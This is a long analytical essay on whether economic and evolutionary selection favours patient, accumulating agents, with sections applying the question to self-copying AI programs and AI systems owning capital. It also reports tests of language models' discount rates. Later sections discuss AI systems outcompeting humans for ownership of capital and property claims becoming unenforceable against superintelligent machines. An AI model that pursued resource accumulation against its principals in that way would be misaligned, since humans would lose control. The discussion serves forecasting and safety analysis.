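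The migrant comparison is good evidence that parents pass something on to their children, which selection among families requires, but much weaker evidence about how they pass it on. Five centuries are only about 17 of Rogers's generations, and Galor and Özak attribute the changes since 1500 to cultural evolution, in which learning and imitation may matter as much as the number of children. Hofstede's index also measures a broad cultural attitude, so a high score does not necessarily mean a ρ near zero.

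### Agents that copy themselves and do not age

Neither part of Rogers's argument applies to a program that makes exact copies of itself and doesn't deteriorate with age. A copy shares everything with the original, and the original never becomes too old to make more. The remaining reasons for such a program to discount the future are the chance of being destroyed and the growth of the population.

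Suppose that the chance of destruction is 0.1% a year. The favoured discount factor on copies is then 0.999/λ, where λ is the yearly growth factor:

| Population | Favoured discount rate per year | Copies planned for ten years' time that are worth one now |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 100% | 1,034 |
| Doubles every ten years | 7.3% | 2.02 |
| Doubles every century | 0.8% | 1.08 |
| Constant | 0.1% | 1.01 |

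In the fastest-growing population, a program that waited ten years to make a hundred copies at once would fall behind, because its rivals would each have about a thousand descendants by then. Selection during a rapid expansion therefore favours a very high discount rate on copies, even among agents that hardly ever die.

Robson and colleagues note that crowding must eventually stop a population's growth, and the favoured discount rate then falls to the death rate. Expansion into space would only delay this. A population that spreads outwards at a constant speed and fills the volume it reaches grows with the cube of time, so its yearly growth rate after t years is 3/t, which is 3% after a century and 0.3% after a millennium.

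*Individual and social discounting in a viscous population* (Sozou, 2009) models a constant population of asexual organisms that live in groups, where an individual may die alone or along with its whole group. Selection favours discounting benefits to oneself at the total death rate, the sum of these two risks. It generally favours a lower rate for benefits to the group, because relatives remain in the group after the individual dies. The two rates differ most when few organisms move between groups and groups are seldom destroyed. A program that is easy to delete but runs alongside many copies of itself might therefore put little weight on its own future and a great deal on the group's.

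### Why a high rate can mean caring only about the end

An agent can discount future copies of itself at a high rate without caring about the present. Suppose a program cares only about its share of the population 20 years from now. If the population doubles every year, a copy made today will have 1,048,576 descendants by then, counting itself, while a copy made next year will have 524,288. The program will therefore give up two copies next year for one today. Inferring its time preference from that choice would give a discount rate of 100% a year, even though the program gives no weight to anything that happens before year 20.

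The time-neutral person who takes 100 now because the bank pays 12% is reasoning the same way. In both cases the early gain is worth more because it can grow. Biologists already measure success this way. Robson and Szentes define an individual's reproductive value as the share of the population that its descendants make up in the limit, as time goes to infinity. When the population is growing, the discount rate on offspring follows from that definition.

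An animal cannot work out its share of a population centuries ahead, so selection can only give it urges that lead to offspring at the right times. A program that can plan might behave the same way without those urges, perhaps because it values descendants for their own sake. The fast-growing population in the table therefore gives little reason to hope that competition will preserve enjoyment of the present.

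### Successors that differ from their makers

The models so far assume that offspring inherit traits exactly. *The evolution of intergenerational discounting in offspring quality* (2005) reports simulations and analytical models in which inherited traits change over the generations. Higher mutation rates reduced both investment in each offspring and total reproductive effort, because a distant descendant may no longer carry the trait that made its ancestor invest. Sexual reproduction had the same effect, for the same reason, when compared with reproduction from a single parent. Robson and colleagues also found that sexual reproduction reduces what parents give to newborns, even though it can make parents more patient about their own resources.

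Rogers's formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. Its ln 2 is −ln r with r = 1/2, where r is the chance that the child shares the parent's gene. A program replaced by a new version every year is in much the same position as the ageing mother. If each new version has a 99% chance of keeping the trait that leads it to invest in successors, the favoured discount is about 1% a year. If the chance is 90%, the discount rises to about 10.5%, and the lineage will invest much less far ahead.

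Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies programs that design their own successors, which may have little in common with them. Each program has a fixed set of probabilities for what it will design. People decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness. Harris measures a program's long-run success by its **lineage exponent**, which is the geometric mean, over an ever longer run of generations, of its descendants' average fitness in each generation.

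Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.1. After one generation A's line is three times the size of B's. But A's line then stops growing while B's grows by 10% a generation, so B's is larger from the thirteenth generation onwards and eventually makes up almost the whole population. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 1.1 for B, and A's early lead does not affect them. Selection in this model therefore favours whatever leads a program to design good successors, even if it greatly reduces the program's immediate success.

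This resembles patience, but the programs in the model need not have any preferences about time. Fitness also need not rise. Harris describes a single line of programs in which each is less fit than the one before. To guarantee that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level, he assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has some minimum chance of producing a locked copy, which can only produce copies of itself. The model also leaves out communication and strategic behaviour among the programs.

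The people who allocate computing power can make long-term investment impossible by giving none to weak programs. A program might need to design a few generations of weak successors on the way to much better ones. Its line can recover and win if the weak successors still get some computing power, but it ends if every member of one generation gets none.

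## Does the result carry over to future agents?

The theorems about saving describe households that live forever and never change their minds. Real savers are less steady, because families change decision-makers every thirty years or so and foundations change staff more often. Anyone who expects patient agents to win out in the far future therefore has to explain what will be different by then. Christiano's explanation is that values will be copied more accurately, Hanson's is that agents will plan better, and Trammell and Patel's is that machines will be able to do all the work.

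### Agents that can pass on their values

Christiano argues that any agent with goals for the distant future, whether happy people or copies of itself, has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend them. Selection should therefore not favour selfish goals over generous ones, yet most creatures care mainly about themselves and the near term. One reason he gives is that animals do not work backwards from a distant goal, so evolution could only give them local urges that happen to lead to growth. The other is that reproduction copies values badly. Parents cannot choose their children's values, and to last, a foundation must keep hiring people, whose views pull it back toward those of the general population.

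Intelligent machines might remove both obstacles, because they could plan and their makers could choose their values. Whoever cares most about the next generation's world would then do most to shape it. Christiano mentions three ways this could happen. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, people who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and people who care about the next century's government will spend their political influence on that instead of on winning today. The high discount rates that selection favours in growing populations do not contradict him, since an agent that cares only about the distant outcome may still want its copies early.

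He is also optimistic about what these agents would want. He guesses that a future shaped by humanity's combined long-term preferences would be worse than one shaped by his own, as he judges it, by a factor of perhaps ten and probably not a thousand. This is a separate claim, and a critic has attacked it with the replicator equation, which evolutionary game theorists use to track how groups' shares of a population change:

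dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share, fᵢ is the rate at which it spreads, and f̄ is the average rate across the population. Suppose that people who care about the far future and broadly share Christiano's values start as 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5 a year, while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. Their share reaches about 10% after five years and 60% after ten. If their rate is only 1.1, they need about 46 years to reach half the population. The arithmetic is the same as for the two savers with different patience.

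The critic then adds fanatics, who care about the far future just as much but want something terrible from it. They start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. The first group now rises to just over 20% after about eight years and then declines. By year 20 it is back to about 1%, and nearly everyone else is a fanatic.

The critic chose these rates for illustration and concedes that no fanatical group is likely to outpace everyone else forever. Fanatical movements have spread fast in times of fear and crisis, but people with Christiano's values may reason better and compromise more readily, which can win them influence beyond their numbers. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The example shows that a patient group can outcompete short-sighted groups and still lose to equally patient rivals, so even if we were sure that patient groups win, we would not know what the winners want.

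The critic also doubts that caring about the future brings influence. People who take the far future seriously have reason to be cautious, because they think more is at stake, know how little they can foresee, and may be unsure of their own values. A politician who thinks only about the next election can accidentally alter the next thousand years by taking a country out of a climate treaty. But such accidents have no consistent effect, while a group that keeps reinvesting its influence gains a little every year, and the argument for selection depends on those steady gains.

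### Why has it not happened already?

In his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson describes history as a fierce competition to control the future. He says nearly all the successful behaviour has been short-term, because planning far ahead is hard. Farmers learned to plan a year ahead, saving grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Modern organisations can manage modest plans over a few years but fail badly at longer ones. If competition lasts long enough, Hanson expects units that can plan much further ahead to dominate.

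He welcomes this and wants to hasten the date when it begins, which he calls "Long View Day", because he thinks neglect of the long run may be the biggest thing wrong with the world today. Nobody would have to coordinate, since any nation, firm or family that learns to plan further ahead helps itself. He admits that he is wary of powerful entities with preferences unlike ours. But he argues that if ordinary people discount the future, it will always be neglected unless we create such entities.

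In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asks why patient agents have not already won, given that competition has been running for billions of years. His main evidence that they have not is that financial returns have long been well above growth rates. An organisation that reinvested everything at 5% while the rest of the economy grew at 3% would go from a millionth of all wealth to about half in roughly 700 years. Some churches and universities are older than that, and none of them owns close to half of the world's wealth.

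Hanson's other evidence concerns competence. Projects that cost more than a billion dollars take up 8% of world production, and they usually run late, go over budget and cost more than they are worth. The physicist Freeman Dyson found that big, slow projects consistently failed, while fast experiments often succeeded. Families that become rich often lose the money within three generations, because the grandchildren do not learn the habits that built it. The clearest exception Hanson finds is religious and ideological groups, which make sacrifices now to win converts and teach the young.

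The gap between returns and growth is weaker evidence of neglect than he suggests. By the Ramsey equation, if consumption grows at 2% a year and η is 2, even time-neutral savers will want a return of 4%. They will also spend enough of that return for their wealth to grow at only 2%, no faster than the economy. Returns could therefore exceed growth for centuries without anyone discounting the future merely because it is later. The gap does show that few agents have saved enough, for long enough, to become much richer relative to everyone else.

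Hanson offers three explanations. First, human genes may still determine how much cultures discount the future, at Rogers's factor of two per generation. Second, people may reason so badly about distant plans that cultures learned not to trust them with such plans, or with reserves they could steal. Cultures would then have put their efforts into converts, children, prestige and war, which are harder to mismanage. Third, cultures may learn slowly and have so far found ways to act for the long run in only a few areas. Hanson leans toward the third.

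If genes are the obstacle, agents without genes will not face it. If the obstacle is bad planning or slow learning, it should shrink as planning improves. Hanson thinks much of the problem is a lack of accountability, because a failed five-year plan can wreck a planner's career, but a fifty-year plan may not fail until that career is over. He suggests prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and organisations that humans control less tightly and that grow or shrink according to how well they plan.

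Theft is harder for future agents to avoid. Even if its managers plan well, a reserve that will be worth half the world in 700 years will be worth stealing long before then.

### When returns stop falling

Trammell and Patel's argument does not require agents with unusual values or foresight. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates without limit unless something interrupts it, such as a large war or a spendthrift heir. They think he was wrong about the past because accumulation used to limit itself. Capital needs workers to use it, and a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. When the rich added capital faster than the workforce grew, the return on each unit fell and wages rose.

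They compare capital owners to the owners of oases in a desert. An owner who digs a new oasis earns more, but if all the owners keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls. Similarly, capital's share of income in the developed world stayed between 20% and 40% instead of climbing as capital accumulated.

Machines that can do any job would remove this limit. Extra capital would no longer need extra workers to be useful, so accumulating it would no longer push down the return. Capital's share of income would then rise toward 100%, and income would become about as unequal as the ownership of capital.

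Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Shares matter most because companies own the kind of capital that automation makes more productive. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which would contribute little to an automated economy. If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at, say, 0.95. The highest on record for income in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

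They expect inequality to keep growing beyond that point, because the rich save more and can earn higher returns. Private companies, which are mostly closed to small investors, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Newcomers would also lose their usual ways of catching up. The young could no longer build savings from wages, and new founders could no longer displace old fortunes, because the entrepreneurs would be machines that already had owners.

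Here the return on capital stays high, whereas in Becker's economy the most patient household pushes it down until everyone else sells. Someone who owns a little capital could therefore become very rich even as their share of the total shrinks toward zero, but someone who owns none would have no wages to live on.

High returns can also speed up selection if people differ in the fraction of investment income they reinvest. Suppose one family reinvests 90% and another 80%, and the first starts with 1% of their combined wealth. At a return of 5%, their fortunes grow by 4.5% and 4% a year, and the first family needs about 960 years to hold half of the combined wealth. At a return of 50%, their fortunes grow by 45% and 40% a year, and the first family needs only about 130 years.

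Trammell and Patel conclude that the earth will go to people with four traits:

1. They start out richest.
2. They are the most patient, or save as if they were.
3. They invest in the way closest to the Kelly rule, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run.
4. They are the most willing and able to commit themselves and their heirs to all this.

Selection among families depends on heirs inheriting patience along with the money. This is its weakest point, and the fourth trait addresses it. A trust can already leave wealth to descendants without letting them spend it quickly, and AI agents may be much easier than people to bind to a fixed policy. The first trait has a permanent effect only if large fortunes keep earning higher returns than small ones.

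The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that returns would stay high enough for capital to grow without limit. Each new machine would have to earn more than it loses in value plus the reward that savers want for waiting. For the newest AI hardware, he thinks the yearly loss could plausibly be 30%, mostly because newer models make old ones obsolete. If savers also want 3% for waiting, the next machine must earn more than 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If a shortage of land or energy pushes the return below that level, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital taking 70% or 80% of income. Faster progress could help or hinder accumulation, because it makes machines better at replacing workers but also makes last year's machines lose their value sooner.

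Albrecht's objection is a good reason to doubt that labour's share of income will fall to zero, but a much weaker reason to doubt the forecast about who will own the capital. He assumes all savers are equally impatient. If they differed, the return on capital would fall until only the most patient wanted to hold any, as in Becker's model. Very patient savers would also keep accumulating a little longer, since with a ρ of zero they would need 30% instead of 33%. If Albrecht is right, the patient may still end up with the capital, but everyone else will go on earning wages.

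### Would property last?

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but attacks several premises that Trammell and Patel never state. These are that humans will remain the main owners of capital, that they will keep making sensible decisions in a world where machines think far better than they do, and that everyone will go on respecting property claims however large they become, even claims to whole galaxies. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who likens asserting legal ownership over superintelligent machines to writing a claim on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

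Mowshowitz expects humans to lose their place in the property system even if property law survives. He thinks that if AI systems are allowed to own property, those instructed to maximise returns will end up with the capital. If AI systems cannot own property, he expects them to find it hard to trade, and the system may stop working properly.

Selection for patience could continue in the first case, with machines as the savers. The theorems don't require savers to be human, so people could lose nearly everything even if the forecast about patience came true. The forecast is less likely to hold if the law stops protecting property, because saving is an advantage only to agents who can keep what they save. Wealth would then go to whoever could seize and hold it. A patient agent might prepare by building up its defences, but a less cautious rival could spend the same resources on attack.

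### What would stop the process?

Trammell and Patel recommend a high tax on capital, at rates that rise with wealth. Rising rates are needed to hold back the growth of the largest fortunes relative to others, because a flat tax on investment income lowers every saver's return equally, so a patient saver's share grows as before. Trammell and Patel make a similar point about a flat tax on consumption that the government pays back in equal amounts to everyone. They say this would still lead to complete concentration of capital in the long run.

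Owners may move their capital to avoid such a tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5%, she would have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after about a decade. At a return of 100%, this would take a year at most. Capital might also move to international waters or outer space, where no country could tax it. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would need worldwide agreement, and they worry that a country that refused might outgrow the others and become too powerful to punish.

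Albrecht replies that savers could avoid even a worldwide tax by saving less. There would then be less capital per worker, so wages would fall and workers would end up paying for the tax. This is a serious objection if the tax is meant to help workers while they still earn wages. But if rich savers respond by spending more, their share stops growing, which is enough to halt selection.

A government could instead require everyone to spend at least a fixed fraction of their wealth each year. Under logarithmic utility, a saver spends a fraction of her wealth roughly equal to her ρ, so a minimum of 3% would make everyone with a ρ below about 3% behave alike. Time neutrality would then bring no advantage over mild impatience. American foundations already have to pay out 5% a year. Trammell and Patel think this rule will hardly matter once returns are many times higher, and that foundations can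 largely get around it anyway.

But high returns alone would not make the rule harmless. A family that spends 1% of its wealth each year gains about 4% a year relative to a foundation that spends 5%, whatever return they both earn. Mowshowitz worries instead that it is hard to say what would count as spending, and that forcing the owners of gigantic fortunes to consume them might waste resources on an enormous scale.

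War and expropriation stop selection only if they hit the biggest savers hardest. A war that destroys half of every fortune leaves all the shares unchanged. But if a government cut the share of the patient saver in the 230-year example back to 1% of total wealth once a century, it would never rise above about 7%. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI could help create a world stable enough for such shocks to disappear. Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution if voters keep control of the government. If a small group takes over, he expects it to share some of the wealth, but not enough to prevent extreme inequality.

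Spendthrift heirs have been the other great limit on family fortunes. Today the children of a spendthrift can start again by working. Trammell and Patel point out that in a fully automated economy they could not, so one splurge would ruin a family for good. Spendthrift heirs would therefore end some dynasties, but selection would continue because the wealth would pass to families that had found ways to prevent splurges.

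Trammell and Patel also favour taxing large inheritances. About half of what people leave is money they did not live long enough to spend, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than a tax on the living would. Mowshowitz replies that in such a world the very rich may never die.

Suppose governments do permanently limit how far the highest income can exceed the median. Trammell and Patel think families with the most children might then come to predominate. Today, a large family has to divide its inheritance and education spending among more heirs, which reduces what each can earn. If no one earned wages and income inequality were limited, this disadvantage would be much smaller, and each extra child would bring the family another share.

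A cap on inequality would thus shift competition from saving to reproduction. This would favour a discount rate equal to mortality plus population growth, which could be far from zero. If programs that copy themselves could also claim a share for every copy, those that copied themselves fastest would have the advantage. Voters who adopted the cap because they didn't want the most patient savers to own the world might object just as much to this outcome.

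### How patient are current AI models?

If AI systems come to own or manage much of the world's capital, selection will start from whatever preferences they already have. Several research groups have tried to measure how today's language models weigh the present against the future.

*EconEvals* (2025) reports a test of 16 models, the newest of them from late 2025. The researchers asked each model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. They then found the yearly interest rate that best fitted its choices:

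| Model | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% |

The other three rates in the test fell between these two, and all five are far below the 39% to 51% that Epper and colleagues estimated for Danes choosing between real sums of money. The answers were also fairly stable when the researchers changed the user's name. Across 36 names, the choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the results and the name for almost none.

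Most of these rates are close to what a person might earn on savings or investments, so the models may just be applying typical returns, and the rates can't be treated as pure time preference. When the researchers specified an interest rate, nearly all the models applied it correctly at least 94% of the time. If the owner of a fortune specified a rate for the model managing it, the model would use that rate, and selection would then act on the owner's patience rather than the model's.

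Language models look far less patient on a standard psychological questionnaire than they did in the *EconEvals* test. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, summarise the answers by a number k, where a sum that arrives after D days is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value today. They found that k was about 0.013 for people and between an eighth and a third of that for language models. But even at an eighth of the human figure, $100 in a year is worth only about $63 now, which implies a discount rate of nearly 60% a year. Some of the gap between the two results may come from testing different models, but measured patience also seems to depend heavily on the test.

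Rios-Sialer and colleagues found other signs of instability. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased present bias in one small model and made a somewhat larger one more patient. They also offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline that only the first payment could meet. About half the time, the small model they studied most closely chose the payment that would come too late, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Some leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time, so this particular failure may be weak evidence about more capable agents.

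*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models discount the future hyperbolically, as people tend to, and interprets this as giving the future considerable weight. The shape of the curve does not establish that, because a hyperbolic discount rate can start very high even though it falls as the delay grows. An agent that discounts this way may also reverse its own plans to save.

Financial advice from AI models implies even more patience. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked about a thousand Americans to write requests for advice, sent them to GPT-5.2, and simulated lifetimes of following its answers. GPT-5.2 recommended saving so much that a standard model of lifetime saving could explain the advice only with a β of 1.034, which would mean valuing next year's well-being more than this year's. The β was 1.054 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.032 for the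 newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

With a more detailed request written by the researchers, GPT-5.2's figure fell to 0.990, a ρ of about 1%. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the models may aim high because people usually save less than their advisers recommend, or that the standard model omits the wish to leave money to heirs. The models also relied on rules of thumb, such as saving round percentages of income. None of this requires a model to have a time preference of its own. But if impatient and patient people all followed the advice, they would save at more similar rates, and selection for patience would be slower.

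Two studies of language models also give general reasons for caution. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) inferred discount factors from the job offers that models accepted or rejected in a simulated search. These choices were harder to explain by any consistent preference than the same models' choices in simple games about sharing money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that preferences measured with standard tests did not reliably predict how models behaved in strategic games. The preferences in that study were concern for other players and for the environment, but patience could easily have the same problem.

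None of these experiments gave a model its own money to save or spend over many years, which would match the agents in the forecasts much more closely. The evidence that people can change a model's apparent patience is more useful. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered a small model's internal activity while it was running, and its odds of choosing a long-term answer over a short-term one rose about 3.4-fold. The opposite change made it favour the short term. Selection can only favour agents that exist, but if methods like this work on more capable systems, a developer could create an extremely patient agent without waiting for one to evolve.

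## Which trait is selected: time neutrality, self-control or accumulation?

Market selection favors the agents whose wealth grows fastest, and pure time preference is only one influence on that growth. In Becker's steady state, every household's consumption is constant, so the curvature of its utility function has no effect, and the household with the lowest rate of pure time preference ends up owning all the capital. When consumption can grow, curvature also affects how much agents save, so a time-neutral agent can lose out to an impatient one whose utility is less curved.

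The Ramsey equation, r = ρ + ηg, shows how this happens. A small investor in a large market takes the return r as given and chooses how fast its consumption will grow. Solving for g gives

g = (r − ρ)/η.

Unspent wealth earns r, so the investor's wealth grows at r minus the fraction the investor spends each year. For wealth and consumption to grow at the same rate g, that fraction must be r − g.

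At a return of 5% a year, a time-neutral agent A with an η of 2 spends 2.5% of its wealth each year, and its wealth grows at 2.5%. Agent B, with a ρ of 1% and an η of 1, spends 1%, and its wealth grows at 4%. If B starts with 1% of their combined wealth, it will own half after about 306 years. B gains share despite being less time-neutral, because it consumes less of what it owns.

A expects to be richer later, and its high η means that extra consumption will be worth much less to it then, so its slower growth does not come from short-sightedness. B cares slightly less than A about later well-being, but it minds much less than A does about being poorer now than it will be later. B would outgrow A with any ρ below 2.5%.

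Which agent grows faster depends on the return. At a 2% return, both grow at 1% a year, and below that A grows faster. At 50%, A grows at 25%, while an agent with an η of 1 and a ρ of 20% grows at 30%. If full automation made returns that high, differences in curvature could matter far more than differences in patience.

### Growth, habits and wrong beliefs

In a whole economy the return depends on who owns the wealth, so the example needs a model in which r can change. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, gives each investor a survival index that combines patience, curvature and the accuracy of beliefs. The investor with the lowest index survives, whereas in Blume and Easley's version the highest index wins. Muraviev (2011), in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*, writes out a more general index. For agents with the same beliefs who do not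 compare their consumption with anyone else's, it reduces to

ρ + η(μ − σ²/2),

where μ is the economy's average growth rate and σ is its volatility. The term in brackets is the rate at which the economy grows in the long run. Without volatility, the index is just the Ramsey equation again: it is the lowest return at which an agent will save enough to keep pace with the economy.

If the economy grows at 2% a year, A's index is 4% and B's is 3%, so B ends up with everything. At 1% growth they tie, and in a slower economy A wins. With no growth, the lowest ρ wins, as in Becker's model. Anyone who expects both rapid growth and selection for time neutrality therefore has to assume the competitors have similar curvature.

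Wrong beliefs add to the index, but B can be somewhat wrong and still drive out A, whose forecast is exactly right. If volatility is 3% and the economy grows at 2%, B could permanently overestimate growth by up to about 0.4 percentage points and still do so. Yan found that even slight differences in preferences can allow investors with persistently wrong beliefs to dominate. When preferences are the same, the market eliminates such investors, but this takes an extremely long time in Yan's calibrations.

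Concern for status can also change the winner. Muraviev considers people who judge their consumption against a running average of everyone's. If h is the strength of this habit, their effective curvature is η + (1 − η)h. An h of 0.6 lowers A's effective curvature from 2 to 1.4 and its index from 4% to 2.8%, which is enough to beat B. A's ρ is still zero, but it saves more because it expects living standards to rise and wants to keep up with them.

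### The Kelly rule

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found the matching result for risk in 1956. A gambler who reinvests everything gets the fastest long-run growth by betting in proportion to the true probabilities. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) describes this as a strategy that overtakes any other in the long run.

Bob, who lost to Ann by putting 60 of every 100 on heads, was following this rule, but with a wrong belief about the coin. If the coin really had landed heads 60% of the time, the same bets would have made his wealth grow by about 2% per flip. A gambler who wanted the highest average wealth across all possible outcomes with this coin would put everything on heads every time. That average would grow by 20% per flip, but the gambler would have a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten flips.

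Under the Kelly rule, an investor choosing between a safe asset and a risky one puts a fraction (μ − r)/σ² of her wealth in the risky one, where μ and σ now describe that asset. If the safe asset pays 5% and the risky one pays 7% on average with a volatility of 20%, the fraction is a half. Her wealth then grows at 5.5% before spending. Putting everything in the risky asset would bring growth back down to 5%, because large losses do more damage than equally large gains can repair.

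This is how an investor with logarithmic utility (η = 1) behaves, and *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Processes* (2009) infers that natural selection should favour such investors. A, with an η of 2, would put only a quarter of its wealth in the risky asset. That caution lowers its annual growth by about an eighth of a percentage point, far less than it loses to B by spending more.

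The inference holds most clearly when everyone saves at the same fixed rate. Dindo (2017) explains in *Survival in Speculative Markets* that selection does not remove accurate but cautious traders from an economy of bounded size if they choose how much to save. They earn less on their investments, but the uncertainty changes how much they save, and the two effects cancel.

That cancellation happens because, in the standard model, η measures both how much people dislike gambles and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2011) separates these two attitudes and finds that an investor with wrong beliefs can then survive alongside an accurate one or even drive them out. For example, when everyone strongly dislikes risk, risky assets pay well. An investor who is unjustifiably optimistic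 holds more of them, earns the extra return, and can come to dominate the market.

QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* compares agents by two quantities, the long-run growth rate of their investments and the fraction of their wealth they spend. An agent's wealth grows at the first rate minus the second. Patience, curvature, optimism and habit affect survival only through these two quantities, so agents that differ considerably in those traits can do equally well.

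Selection may favour an attitude to risk that a population has as a whole but none of its members has. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) gives an example in which a safe choice gives every individual one offspring, while a risky choice gives everyone who takes it either four offspring or a quarter of one, with equal probability. In the long run, the population does not grow if everyone makes the same choice, but it grows by 25% a generation if half choose each option. A program with many copies might do best by making some of them take risks and others avoid them.

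Most agents would also not want the fastest-growing strategy. *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* notes that it maximises an agent's expected utility only if that utility is logarithmic. If A invested and saved like B, it would have more wealth but be worse off by its own standards, because it would have given up consumption when it was poor in order to consume more when it was rich.

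### Why selection would not stop at neutrality

Neither Yan nor Muraviev states this, but the formula for g also implies that selection would continue to favor lower values of ρ below zero. A lower ρ gives faster growth, and zero has no special role in the formula, although it matters to philosophers.

Agent C has the same η as A but a ρ of −1%, so it gives next year's well-being slightly more weight than this year's. At a return of 5% it grows at 3% and spends 2%, so it outgrows A. If it starts with 1% of their combined wealth, it owns half after about 920 years. An agent with a ρ of −3% would grow at 4% and spend 1%, exactly like B. As ρ approaches −5%, growth approaches the full 5% and spending approaches zero.

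Behaviour that fits such preferences already exists. The saving advice that Choukhmane and colleagues got from GPT-5.2 implied a ρ of about −3%. An agent that followed this advice, for whatever reason, would outgrow an otherwise similar time-neutral agent.

Selection thus favours low spending, whatever the reason for it. At the extreme, an agent spends only on things that help it grow, such as repairs, research and defence. A time-neutral agent may spend far more than this or, if the curvature of its utility function is low enough, may never find it worthwhile to spend on anything that doesn't help it grow.

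### Three possible winners

The forecast is usually about a **time-neutral agent**, which cares about well-being and saves because it expects the proceeds to do more good later. Under the formula, this agent has an advantage over impatient agents with the same curvature, but not over agents that save more for other reasons.

Selection might also favor agents with **ordinary tastes and better self-control**. Suppose someone has logarithmic utility and a ρ of 1%, but present bias leads her to count everything after the present moment at a fraction b of its value. Each year she spends about ρ/b of her wealth, so if b is a half, she spends 2% instead of the 1% she would without the bias. Overcoming the bias would raise her growth rate by as much as lowering an unbiased person's ρ from 2% to 1%, and she would still prefer to have good things somewhat sooner.

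A trust that her heirs cannot break would have the same effect on her family's fortune, so Trammell and Patel include the ability to commit oneself and one's heirs among the winning traits. If people differ more in self-control than in ρ, the early winners may be people much like us, except that they keep to their plans. Once most of the remaining competitors do that too, any advantage has to come from something else.

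An **accumulator** values wealth, growth or descendants for their own sake. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson expects evolution to produce agents of this kind, and calls this "one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions I know". He thinks descendants who knew directly that they wanted more descendants would find it easier to work out what to do in new and varied conditions than humans, who rely on a jumble of habits and desires.

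Hanson argues that the prediction holds for artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and under most forms of government. If a world government rationed reproduction, selection would favour whoever was best at gaining influence over that government. He sees only one way to avoid this, which is to stop evolution almost completely, and that would take a strong government over the whole civilisation. He thinks it would risk slow decay and would not be worth it. In a later addition he concedes that there may be several stable outcomes, and that in some of them maximising reproduction also serves other values, though he doubts that they would last.

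Selection gives weaker grounds for inferring an agent's values than for inferring its behaviour. Hanson himself says that selection favours values that produce roughly the same behaviour as wanting many descendants. An agent that wanted something else, and saw that it needed many descendants to get it, would behave the same way.

In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge doubted that fierce competition leaves only resource maximisers. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet they are enormously diverse, partly because when one species becomes common, selection favours others that specialise against it. Millidge thinks human affection, curiosity and anger at cheats also came from competition, because they helped our ancestors explore and cooperate. He expects similar values among AI systems if many of them have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly and remember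 how others behaved.

This is a good reason to expect variety in how agents compete and what they feel while competing, but a weaker reason to expect them to devote resources to anything that doesn't help them compete. Every surviving species of plankton reproduces, however else it differs from the others. Millidge also acknowledges that AI systems might be able to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, in which case they would not need values as rules of thumb.

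### Could any far-sighted agent copy the winner?

Christiano points out that all long-term goals give the same reasons to gather resources, which suggests that values need not change at all. Suppose a planner wants to create a large number of happy lives, and an accumulator just wants to grow. If both foresee the competition, the planner can save everything for now and spend it later. At a return of 5%, both fortunes grow at 5% until the planner starts spending. Writers on AI call this the strategy-stealing assumption, because an agent with good values can copy whatever strategy its rivals are using.

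If the argument works, selection removes short-sighted or undisciplined agents and leaves the mix of long-term goals unchanged. But the argument faces several objections.

Many agents lose a lot by waiting. To copy the accumulator, A must give up the steady consumption it wants. An agent for which twice the resources are always twice as good loses much less. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith remarks that this assumption of linear value comes from a broadly consequentialist tradition, in which one imagines competing with a machine that wants only paperclips. Both sides then want as many resources as possible and differ only over how to use them at the end. An agent that copies the accumulator can therefore protect goals of this kind better than a wish to live well throughout.

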